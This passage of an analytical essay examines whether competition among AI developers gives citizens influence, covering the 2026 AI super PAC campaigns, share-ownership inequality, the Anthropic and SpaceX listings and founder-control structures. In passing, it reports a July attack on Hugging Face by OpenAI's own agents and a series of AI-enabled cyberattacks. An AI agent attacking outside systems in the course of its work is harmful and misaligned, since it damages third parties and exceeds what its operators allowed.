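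Axios described the FTC inquiry as one into AI safety and reported that it had been under way for weeks, so it also shouldn't count as an antitrust case against the pacing proposals. Investigators with legal powers could still uncover things that a voluntary auditor would not.

### China's companies and the Chinese state

Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also compete with each other, but the state has more ways to direct them. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI companies that received venture funding from both the government and private investors. The government invested first in 71% of cases, which may have encouraged the private investors to follow. The government's investments often give it rights over company decisions.

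This percentage doesn't show how much of the industry the state owns, because it leaves out companies with only private backers. State funding can increase commercial competition by helping new companies start, but it does less for political competition. A Chinese company that disagreed with the government over surveillance would have no independent court in which to challenge it and no opposition party to support.

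Democratic governments invest as well. The United Kingdom started a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in 2026, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign systems. Such a fund by itself adds competitors, but its political effect depends on what the government can demand from the companies in return.

### The United States and China

American companies have developed every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023. Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. If one country were consolidating control over AI, the gap should eventually grow far beyond that range. Even if the gap stays stable, power could still be unequal, because the country with more chips can run more copies of a model.

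In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which the United States called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

Rivals can set up a channel for emergencies and remain rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their 1963 hotline. Joint limits on training, with inspections, would be a larger change. They could reduce the danger of a race and remove the argument that safety rules at home help a foreign enemy. But if two rival governments agreed that only a few licensed companies could build advanced models, they would strengthen those companies everywhere, including in countries whose citizens would have no vote on the agreement.

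### Commercial rivals and political allies

Companies can compete for customers without competing over policy, and competition for customers is easier to measure. In early 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were competing for the same customers, each advised the Trump administration on its plan for AI. All three asked for faster construction of the power supplies that data centres need, so a town that opposed a new power line could not have expected help from any of them.

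The companies disagreed on other matters. OpenAI and Google wanted federal rules to override state laws on AI, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia wanted looser ones. Nvidia and Anthropic hardly compete for customers, so some of the deepest political disagreements are between companies in different parts of the industry.

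Which issues the companies disagree on matters more to citizens than how many companies there are. Even if only three developers remain, citizens have an ally on safety testing if one of them supports a public right to see the results. But they gain only if that developer needs their support badly enough to keep campaigning when its competitors or the government offer it a private deal.

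## Whether AI companies seek voters' support

The US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large public contest in which backers of rival AI developers paid for opposing campaigns over AI policy. One side wanted a single, light set of federal rules to replace state AI laws, while the other wanted stricter rules and for states to stay free to write their own. Both sides relied on politicians who had to win votes, so if rivalry leads AI holders to seek public support, there should be some sign of it in these elections.

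Each side worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on federal elections as long as they don't give it to candidates or plan their spending with them. They grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which removed limits on independent political spending by companies and unions. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. The Nation's *“Gray Money” Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress* (2026) reported that such nonprofits had given PACs at least $642 million by late August.

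### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a political network that started in August 2025, has one super PAC for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a nonprofit (Build American AI). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which has invested in OpenAI, gave Leading the Future $50 million, according to FEC records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

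Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to support candidates who favour stricter regulation. It too has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. HR NEWS (2026) relays a report that Anthropic gave the money on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. That condition may make little difference, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donations on campaigning. In the second quarter of 2026 the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Public First's super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

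The table uses totals that NDTV Profit published after the election, except for the money raised.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by its own account | More than $140 million | $80 million |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

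FEC records confirm only part of these sums. Leading the Future (2026) reported that its main super PAC began the year with $39.3 million, received $25.2 million by the end of March and spent $13.4 million. According to the tracker Citation Needed, the network's super PACs have raised $75.1 million in total. The nonprofit probably holds most of the difference between that and $140 million. It had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Some of the difference may be money that donors promised but never gave.

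Public First's spending is harder to check. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept analysed FEC records and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. By 26 October Public First had spent only another $1.1 million on the general election. It also sent money through other groups, including $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. Even so, the only evidence for most of the $63 million is the network's own statement. Public First spent more than Leading the Future according to the networks' own totals, but less according to FEC records.

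Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win. Three Republicans it supported in competitive races in South Carolina, North Carolina and Montana all lost.

### The primary in Manhattan

The two networks mostly avoided each other's races. The main exception was a Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where the winner was almost certain to go to Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written the RAISE Act. The act, which became law in December 2025, requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and promptly report safety incidents.

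Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. Its early ads accused him of wanting "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Later ads attacked his character, pointing out that he had support in 2022 from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since gone to prison for fraud. Public First answered that Bores was a computer engineer who had seen the danger of unregulated AI and written a law to deal with it.

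| Who paid | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | Against Bores | About $8 million |
| Public First's network | For Bores | $13–15 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | Nearly $2 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | More than $1.7 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The Intercept's total of $21.3 million covers only the first two rows. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, which fits if the smaller groups are included. You Can Push Back belonged to the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Dream NYC's two largest donors worked on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. So people within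 OpenAI were divided over regulation, as were the two companies.

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, had 39.1%. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, as well as Bloomberg's money. He told both groups of AI donors that he would not take direction from them, and promised to regulate AI much as Bores would have.

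Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours AI safety laws, claimed in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling below 10% before Leading the Future got involved. But Public First and its allies then spent about twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, so his rise could have come from their spending as easily as from a backlash.

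Leading the Future failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, but its campaign makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that each network wanted legislators to learn from what happened to Bores. Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted them to expect help.

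### Why donors left

Employees at OpenAI had objected to Leading the Future before the primary. In May they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain its links to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI said publicly that it did not direct the group's activities. Transformer then reported that the head of Build American AI had named OpenAI in a text message as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money, and OpenAI has described the Brockmans' donation as personal.

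By September the Brockmans had dropped their plan to give another $25 million. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Greg Brockman wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Employees had warned managers that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic, according to leaked messages described in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026). In October the investor Ron Conway, the only publicly named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, also said he would not give again.

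OpenAI's researchers could threaten to leave because a competitor wanted to hire them. This is good evidence that rivalry among AI developers can strengthen people who don't run the companies and own little of them. But the researchers' influence came from scarce skills, which most citizens don't have, and it would shrink if AI took over the research.

The networks spent less as the general election approached. The Intercept found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it in competitive races. It had recently reported having $34 million in cash. Its largest late effort was for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose campaign received $4.8 million in spending from two of its super PACs. She lost, in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

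Critics of the industry told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. Part of the pattern has a less dramatic explanation. Many districts reliably elect one party, so the primary decides who goes to Congress. Fewer people also vote in primaries, so spending there can achieve more. But this doesn't explain why Leading the Future's donors withdrew or why the group left so much money unspent.

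### Advertisements about other things

The rule of thumb for courting outsiders is that a faction that needs votes should offer something in return. Most of these advertisements offered voters nothing related to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future had planned, when it launched, to talk about subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration. An early advertisement in Texas praised Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative". American Mission spent about $372,000 showing it, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and Gober won his primary.

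Public First often did the same. Its advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Republican in Utah, quoted Trump's praise of her. In Colorado it gave $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund, which then ran advertisements for Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of AI regulation. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* notes that the arrangement was legal but kept voters from learning before the primary who was paying. Many voters wanted the stricter rules that Public First supported, but it did not campaign on them in these races.

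Build American AI announced advertising and local organising in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin to win public support for data centres that the companies already wanted to build. It did not offer the public any new say in those decisions.

Supporting likely winners can be useful even if it persuades no voters, because the winners will write the laws. According to a New York Times count cited by Common Dreams, the two networks spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans. One of Public First's main beneficiaries, Valerie Foushee, co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Leading the Future has an easier task in Congress than Public First. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can block one. A faction that wants to prevent federal regulation therefore needs much less support than one that wants to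 pass it.

### Musk's money and the exit polls

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times what the two networks claimed together. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts his spending for Republicans in Texas at about $224 million and reports that Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there. It also counts $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly for Republicans, more than twice what FEC records show they and their firm gave to Leading the Future. The Brockmans separately gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

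These donors spent much more on supporting a party and its president than on any policy they had asked voters to judge. That looks more like trying to join the ruler's winning coalition than trying to build a popular alliance. The president can award contracts, punish a supplier or let the industry regulate itself, as he largely did in the White House accord.

Voters were hostile to AI by then. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said it would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Yet in research Rogelberg cited in June, AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters. The surveys measured different things, since someone can call AI a major factor when asked about it and still care more about prices or health care. Many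 people who objected to data centres were thinking of their electricity bills. Public concern also grew during the year, partly because of a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Democratic candidates used this hostility. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres, and both defeated Republican incumbents. Other causes probably mattered more to the national result, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and Trump was unpopular. Still, politicians running against the industry courted voters over AI more openly than anyone else. They might have done so even if every AI developer had agreed about regulation.

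### Candidates who changed their minds

Public opinion affected even candidates whom AI money had helped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. He publicly supported state regulation of AI, which the group's funders oppose.

Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, was less consistent. In 2025 she had condemned a White House attempt to block state AI laws. Leading the Future supported that attempt but endorsed her anyway, and Think Big spent about $292,000 on advertisements for her. She told a reporter that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", then issued a friendlier statement after the reporter contacted the super PAC. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* records several further revisions. If the money influenced her, it made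 her more willing to work with the industry but did not get her to renounce regulation.

An unpopular donor can lose its power to frighten legislators. Suppose supporting an AI safety bill would gain a legislator 2 percentage points among voters, but the industry's attack ads would lose her 5. She would drop the bill. If voters came to distrust the industry so much that the ads lost her only 1 point, she would do better to support the bill despite them. About three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. But a rival super PAC commissioned that poll, and people often don't know who paid for an advertisement.

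The evidence that public opinion changed the developers is weaker. By October OpenAI's executives were calling more often for federal safety rules, while the group Brockman had funded was still supporting opponents of restrictions. Voters' hostility may have influenced the executives, but so may employees' objections and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. A company can also support a federal law because it expects that law to replace stricter state laws.

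### The laws that developers supported

Anthropic supported state AI bills before either super PAC network existed. In 2024 it gave cautious support to an amended version of SB 1047, Scott Wiener's safety bill in California, which OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53, which became law that September and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

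The developers were less divided over New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support when the governor signed it, and both asked for a federal law. But Leading the Future, which received $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife, spent $8 million against the legislator who wrote the act. A company's public position is therefore a poor guide to which political campaigns its leaders will fund.

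The main remaining disagreement is over whether federal rules should override state ones, as OpenAI wants. States can still act when Congress does nothing, so Anthropic's support for state laws gives citizens an ally.

These state laws are the best evidence in this period that a divided industry can help the public. They require developers to publish information whether or not it suits them, which is closer to a lasting right than to a favour. But legislators wrote the laws, and Anthropic did not need to win an election to support them. Kovacevich thinks Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's work on such laws. If so, Anthropic helped the public but also provoked a well-funded campaign against the public's other allies.

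### An election before wide automation

Americans could already vote in 2026, and most working-age adults still earned their living from work. The election therefore can't show whether AI holders would extend political rights to people who lacked them, or whether politicians would still listen to voters after AI had taken most jobs. It is also only one election, in a year when many things besides AI hurt the Republicans. It does show that rich AI holders can disagree enough to fund opposing candidates and still offer voters very little directly.

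Only some of the public's influence in 2026 depended on work. OpenAI's employees had influence because the company needed them. Voters had influence whether or not they had jobs, because candidates needed a majority. Developers also needed towns, because a data centre requires land, power and usually local permission. On election day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Machines can't replace local permission, but a developer can build in another town, and a state or federal government can take the decision away from local voters.

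## Who owns AI companies and who controls them

Voters who wanted to influence AI companies in 2026 had to work through politicians. Shareholders may have a more direct route, but ordinary people gain much power from shares only if they own a substantial fraction of the company and their votes can change the outcome.

### How widely Americans hold shares

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households owned 50.9% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, and the poorest half owned 0.6%, according to Federal Reserve data cited in Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn*. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* reports that the richest 10% owned about 87%. Total household wealth, which includes homes, is less concentrated, with 32.5% held by the top 1% and 2.3% by the bottom half, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*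 (Beren, 2026).

Suppose an AI boom added $10 trillion to the value of households' shares, and every group's holdings grew in proportion. The country has about 134 million households, so the gains would be roughly as follows.

| Households by wealth | Share of the gain | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 51% | $3.8 million |
| Next 9% | 36% | $300,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $23,000 |
| Bottom half | 0.6% | $900 |

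The Fed counts workplace pensions separately, so these figures leave out shares in 401(k) plans and somewhat overstate how concentrated ownership is. The difference is probably modest, since the economist Edward Wolff included retirement accounts and still found that the richest 10% owned 84% of households' shares in 2016.

In the Fed's 2022 survey, 42% of families owned no shares, either directly or through a fund or retirement account, down from 47% in 2019 (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). Beren puts the median holding in the bottom half at $12,600, presumably among families that owned any.

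The stock market then rose by about 78% between the end of 2022 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the median wealth of the richest tenth of families grew by 31% to $3.6 million, according to the Fed survey reported in CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* Among families headed by someone under 35, median wealth fell by 23% to $33,000, mainly because they gained less from businesses they owned.

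### If most income came from capital

The Gini coefficient that Ansell and Samuels used for incomes can also measure how unequally people hold wealth or shares. It is the average gap between the holdings of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. If one of ten people has £5.50 and the other nine have 50p each, the coefficient is 0.45. If one person has all £10, it is 0.9.

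*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The last figure fits the Fed's data, since the four groups in the table would give a coefficient of 0.87 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount.

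Trammell and Patel think these differences will matter more if AI replaces workers. At present, capital needs workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries to about 20–40%. If robots could use the hammers, returns would no longer fall as capital accumulated, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

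If everyone's wealth earned the same return, income would then be about as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the figure to be even higher than 0.75, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to making chips or running models.

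Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the outcome depends on full automation. If some valuable work still needed people, wages could rise and labour's share of income might grow. Governments could also tax capital, but Trammell and Patel argue that only a steeply progressive global tax would keep inequality from becoming extreme.

### Pension funds, foreigners and everyone else

The households in the Fed's figures are only some of the owners of American companies. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2020 that foreigners owned about 40% of American corporate shares, retirement plans and accounts about 30%, and Americans' taxable accounts about 25%. If traditional pension funds held a third of the shares in retirement plans and accounts, they owned about 10% of all American corporate shares. Even the 30% held by all retirement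 plans and accounts was well below the half or more that Peter Drucker expected pension funds to own by 1985.

The foreign owners include companies, governments and rich individuals, and most people have no share in their holdings. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned 2% of its wealth. India's market regulator reported in 2025 that fewer than 10% of Indian households had invested in securities, and most of those investments were in Indian companies.

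Owning so little could hurt poorer countries more after automation. They have grown quickly partly by importing machines and methods that make their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that these countries could no longer grow this way if machines could run without workers. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had, except in countries with natural resources that AI companies want.

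### A saver and a founder

The median account in Vanguard's workplace retirement plans held about $38,000 at the end of 2024. If all of it were in an S&P 500 fund, and AI companies made up 40% of the fund, the saver would have $15,200 in AI companies and would gain another $15,200 if those shares doubled in value.

Dario Amodei kept about 237 million Anthropic shares after the company's stock-market listing in November, according to figures in Financial Express that include some options. They were worth about $19.7 billion at the offer price of $83, so if the share price doubled, he would gain roughly 1.3 million times as much as the saver. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If Amodei gave away that portion before the price doubled, he would still gain about 260,000 times as much as she would.

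### Growing before listing

Brotman complains that AI companies do much of their growing before ordinary people can invest, which fits a longer trend. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology and ideas, which outsiders find hard to judge. Large investors can study a developer's secret research before buying shares, but small investors can't, so they offer less. Publishing the research to attract small investors could help competitors.

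American rules also keep most people out. Young companies generally take money only from individuals with more than $1 million, excluding their home, or an income above $200,000 ($300,000 for a couple). Using a commercial database of deals, Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026) found in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* that these investors' yearly investments in early-stage companies grew from $0.4 billion in 2004 to $15 billion in 2022. By then, their investments since 2004 were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have been worth in a fund tracking listed shares.

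Gocmen and colleagues estimated the effect on inequality by dividing these returns among rich households and comparing the result with a scenario in which the same households earned only the return on the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies. The extra returns explained 26% of the growth in the wealth share of the top 0.5% between 2010 and 2022. If that share had grown by 4 percentage points, for example, the extra returns would explain about one point.

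A tax break for rich investors also kept companies private for longer. After 2008, Congress gradually exempted gains on shares in certain small companies from tax. Gocmen and colleagues found that eligible companies became about 5 percentage points more likely to remain private.

The estimates come from a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, and they depend on how Gocmen and colleagues assigned the returns to households. They also stop before the AI boom and cover startups of all kinds. A few very successful companies raise the average return, and most early investments do much worse. A saver with access to one or two startups could easily have lost her money.

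The sums have grown much larger since then. Private AI companies raised $226 billion in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and three deals made up 71% of that total, according to *What happens when AI giants go public?* (Ali, 2026). Most of the money came from venture capital firms, technology companies and governments' investment funds. Venture firms invest partly on behalf of pension funds and universities, so some ordinary people had an indirect, though usually very small, stake.

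### The listings of 2026

Trammell and Patel complained that a saver could not buy xAI through a 401(k) plan but the sultan of Oman could buy it directly. That changed in June 2026, when xAI's owner, SpaceX, listed its shares. Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest share offering ever, which initially raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to list in 2026 but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

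Whether savers own the new companies depends on which index their fund follows. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered easier rules for very large companies but decided in June to keep the existing ones for the S&P 500. Those rules require a company to have traded for 12 months and made a profit over the past year, including the latest quarter. It must also have offered at least 10% of its shares to the public, according to Axios' *Surprise! S&P will not change its rules to get SpaceX in early* (2026), while SpaceX planned to offer less than 5%. Analysts cited in Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026) didn't expect SpaceX to make an annual profit before 2027.

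The Nasdaq-100 can admit a very large company after 15 trading days. SpaceX joined in July.

| Company | Status in early December 2026 | Nasdaq-100 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Listed | Included | June 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic | Listed | Joins on 21 December | November 2027 at the earliest |
| OpenAI | Private | Not eligible | Not eligible |

Anthropic must also become profitable to join the S&P 500. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although most of that was an accounting charge that used no cash.

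Funds and other products holding more than $800 billion track the Nasdaq-100, and a JPMorgan analyst expected them to buy over $12 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026). That is about 1.5% of their money, so a $38,000 account invested entirely in such a fund would hold about $570 of Anthropic. Savers in S&P 500 funds have to wait for a direct stake, though they hold indirect ones through Amazon and Alphabet. Funds that track the whole American market can add new companies sooner.

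Individual investors could also buy shares in the offering itself. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of it for them. The Tech Portal's figures imply that the company has about 13 billion issued shares, of which it initially offered 980 million. If individuals bought their full 20%, they got about 1.5% of the company.

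So savers can now invest in these companies, but only after large gains in value. Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At the offer price in November 2026, it was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' options, or 24 times as much. The value of each share rose less because the company issued many new shares in between.

Buying late can also spare savers some losses, since index funds never buy startups that fail before listing. But Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, fell below $83 and then recovered, so first-day buyers took a considerable risk too. Ali worries that listings mainly let early investors sell their shares. Anthropic bars most existing shareholders from selling for up to 180 days and its founders for up to a year, but about 3.6 billion shares can be sold earlier. Index funds must buy on a fixed date, whether or not insiders are selling.

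### Owners who do not manage

Even a wide distribution of shares might not give the owners control. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made this point in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). The telephone company AT&T had more than 500,000 shareholders, and the largest owned less than 1% of it. No shareholder had enough votes to replace the directors, and none stood to gain enough to justify organising thousands of others to do so. The managers, who proposed the directors, therefore ran the company almost as if they owned it. Berle and Means found that managers controlled nearly half of the 200 largest American companies outside finance.

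They also described companies where a small group kept control through a legal device, such as issuing shares without votes. Several AI companies are controlled this way, and their other shareholders could not take control even if they all acted together.

Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon give every share one vote and have no majority owner. Voting power at these companies is less scattered than it was among the small owners Berle and Means described, because index funds hold the shares of millions of savers and a few managers vote them. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held an average of 20.5% of each S&P 500 company. The three cast about 25% of the votes, since many other shareholders don't vote. The paper projected that their share of the votes could reach about 40% within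 two decades.

Those votes could decide a close contest, but the managers have little financial reason to use them aggressively. Suppose a manager's funds own 7% of an AI company, and the manager could raise the company's value by $100 million by pressing for better oversight. The funds' investors would gain $7 million, but a manager charging a yearly fee of 0.05% would earn only $3,500 more a year, far less than the work would cost. The manager would also risk offending a company whose retirement plan it might want to run, and politicians who already worry about its power. Bebchuk and Hirst conclude that index managers tend to defer too much to companies' executives.

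The three managers have begun to let some investors direct the votes on their shares. An investor usually picks a voting policy from a short list, such as following the directors' recommendations or giving more weight to social and environmental concerns, and the manager votes accordingly. Few individuals have chosen a policy. In Vanguard's 2024 trial, about 2% of eligible investors did. In workplace plans, whoever runs the plan generally decides, rather than the worker.

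If many more savers took part, they would have real influence at Microsoft or Nvidia. They would vote in proportion to their money, so a saver with $38,000 would have one hundredth of the influence of an investor with $3.8 million.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic has separated profits from control more thoroughly than most listed companies. According to Lichtenberg, its listing prospectus divides its shares into five classes.

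| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None in ordinary matters |
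| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on a few matters |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote, as Protos points out. The seven also own Class A shares that carry roughly another 11%, giving them about 61% of the vote with about 13% of the issued shares. They have pledged to give away most of their shares, but will still control the Class F share if they do. It lapses only when the number of founders in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days.

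The trust, rather than the founders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Its trustees in October included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They own no part of Anthropic through the trust, and Anthropic said when it introduced the arrangement in 2023 that trustees would choose their own successors. The Class F share carries the power to fill the other three seats, so public shareholders cannot elect any directors on their own.

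Outside shareholders could still matter if the founders fell out. When no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share follows the Class A holders' vote. If one founder left and the remaining six split evenly over a merger, outside shareholders could decide the matter, and each side would have a reason to court them. This is a small example of an elite split that gives outsiders influence, and it works only because the founders wrote the rule into their agreement. The largest outside investors would benefit most from it.

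Suppliers can have power over a company even without votes. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares but cannot vote them on ordinary matters. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. A supplier that delayed a data centre could affect Anthropic's plans more than a shareholder with 10% of the vote.

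### Control at the other companies

| Company | Who has control | How |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each give him more than 61% of the vote |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shares with ten votes each give them just over half of the vote |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk and other insiders | Ten votes a share, against one for the public |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | It appoints every director and can remove them |

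Alphabet's founders own roughly 12% of the company, about the same proportion as Zuckerberg owns of Meta. Alphabet also has a class of non-voting shares, which many index funds hold. The founders could sell all their non-voting shares without losing any control.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, places a body with a public purpose above its investors. That body, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company after the reorganisation of October 2025, but its power comes from special rights rather than that stake. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the check each body provides on the other.

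Legal control can fail, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. A trust that tried to overrule Anthropic's founders could face the same problem, since employees may side with the people they work for and are free to join a competitor.

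### The defence of founder control

Investors may want a developer to release a model before it is safe. Suppose a six-month delay would cost Anthropic's shareholders $50 billion in lost business but reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the accident would destroy the company, the lower risk would be worth about $15 billion to shareholders, so they would vote for release. But if the accident would do $20 trillion of damage to the world, the lower risk would be worth $200 billion to everyone together, which is more than the delay would cost. Directors whom shareholders can't remove are free to choose the delay.

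Anthropic defends its structure in roughly these terms. Its prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". When the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its models safe and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose and the interests of others it affects. The law lets shareholders, but not the public, sue over that balance, so a board that nobody can pressure may be the more reliable protection.

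Founder control hasn't obviously hurt investors either. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies listing with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable companies by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept shares with few votes, so the share structure may not have caused the higher returns. Ritter's comparison also leaves out effects on people other than shareholders.

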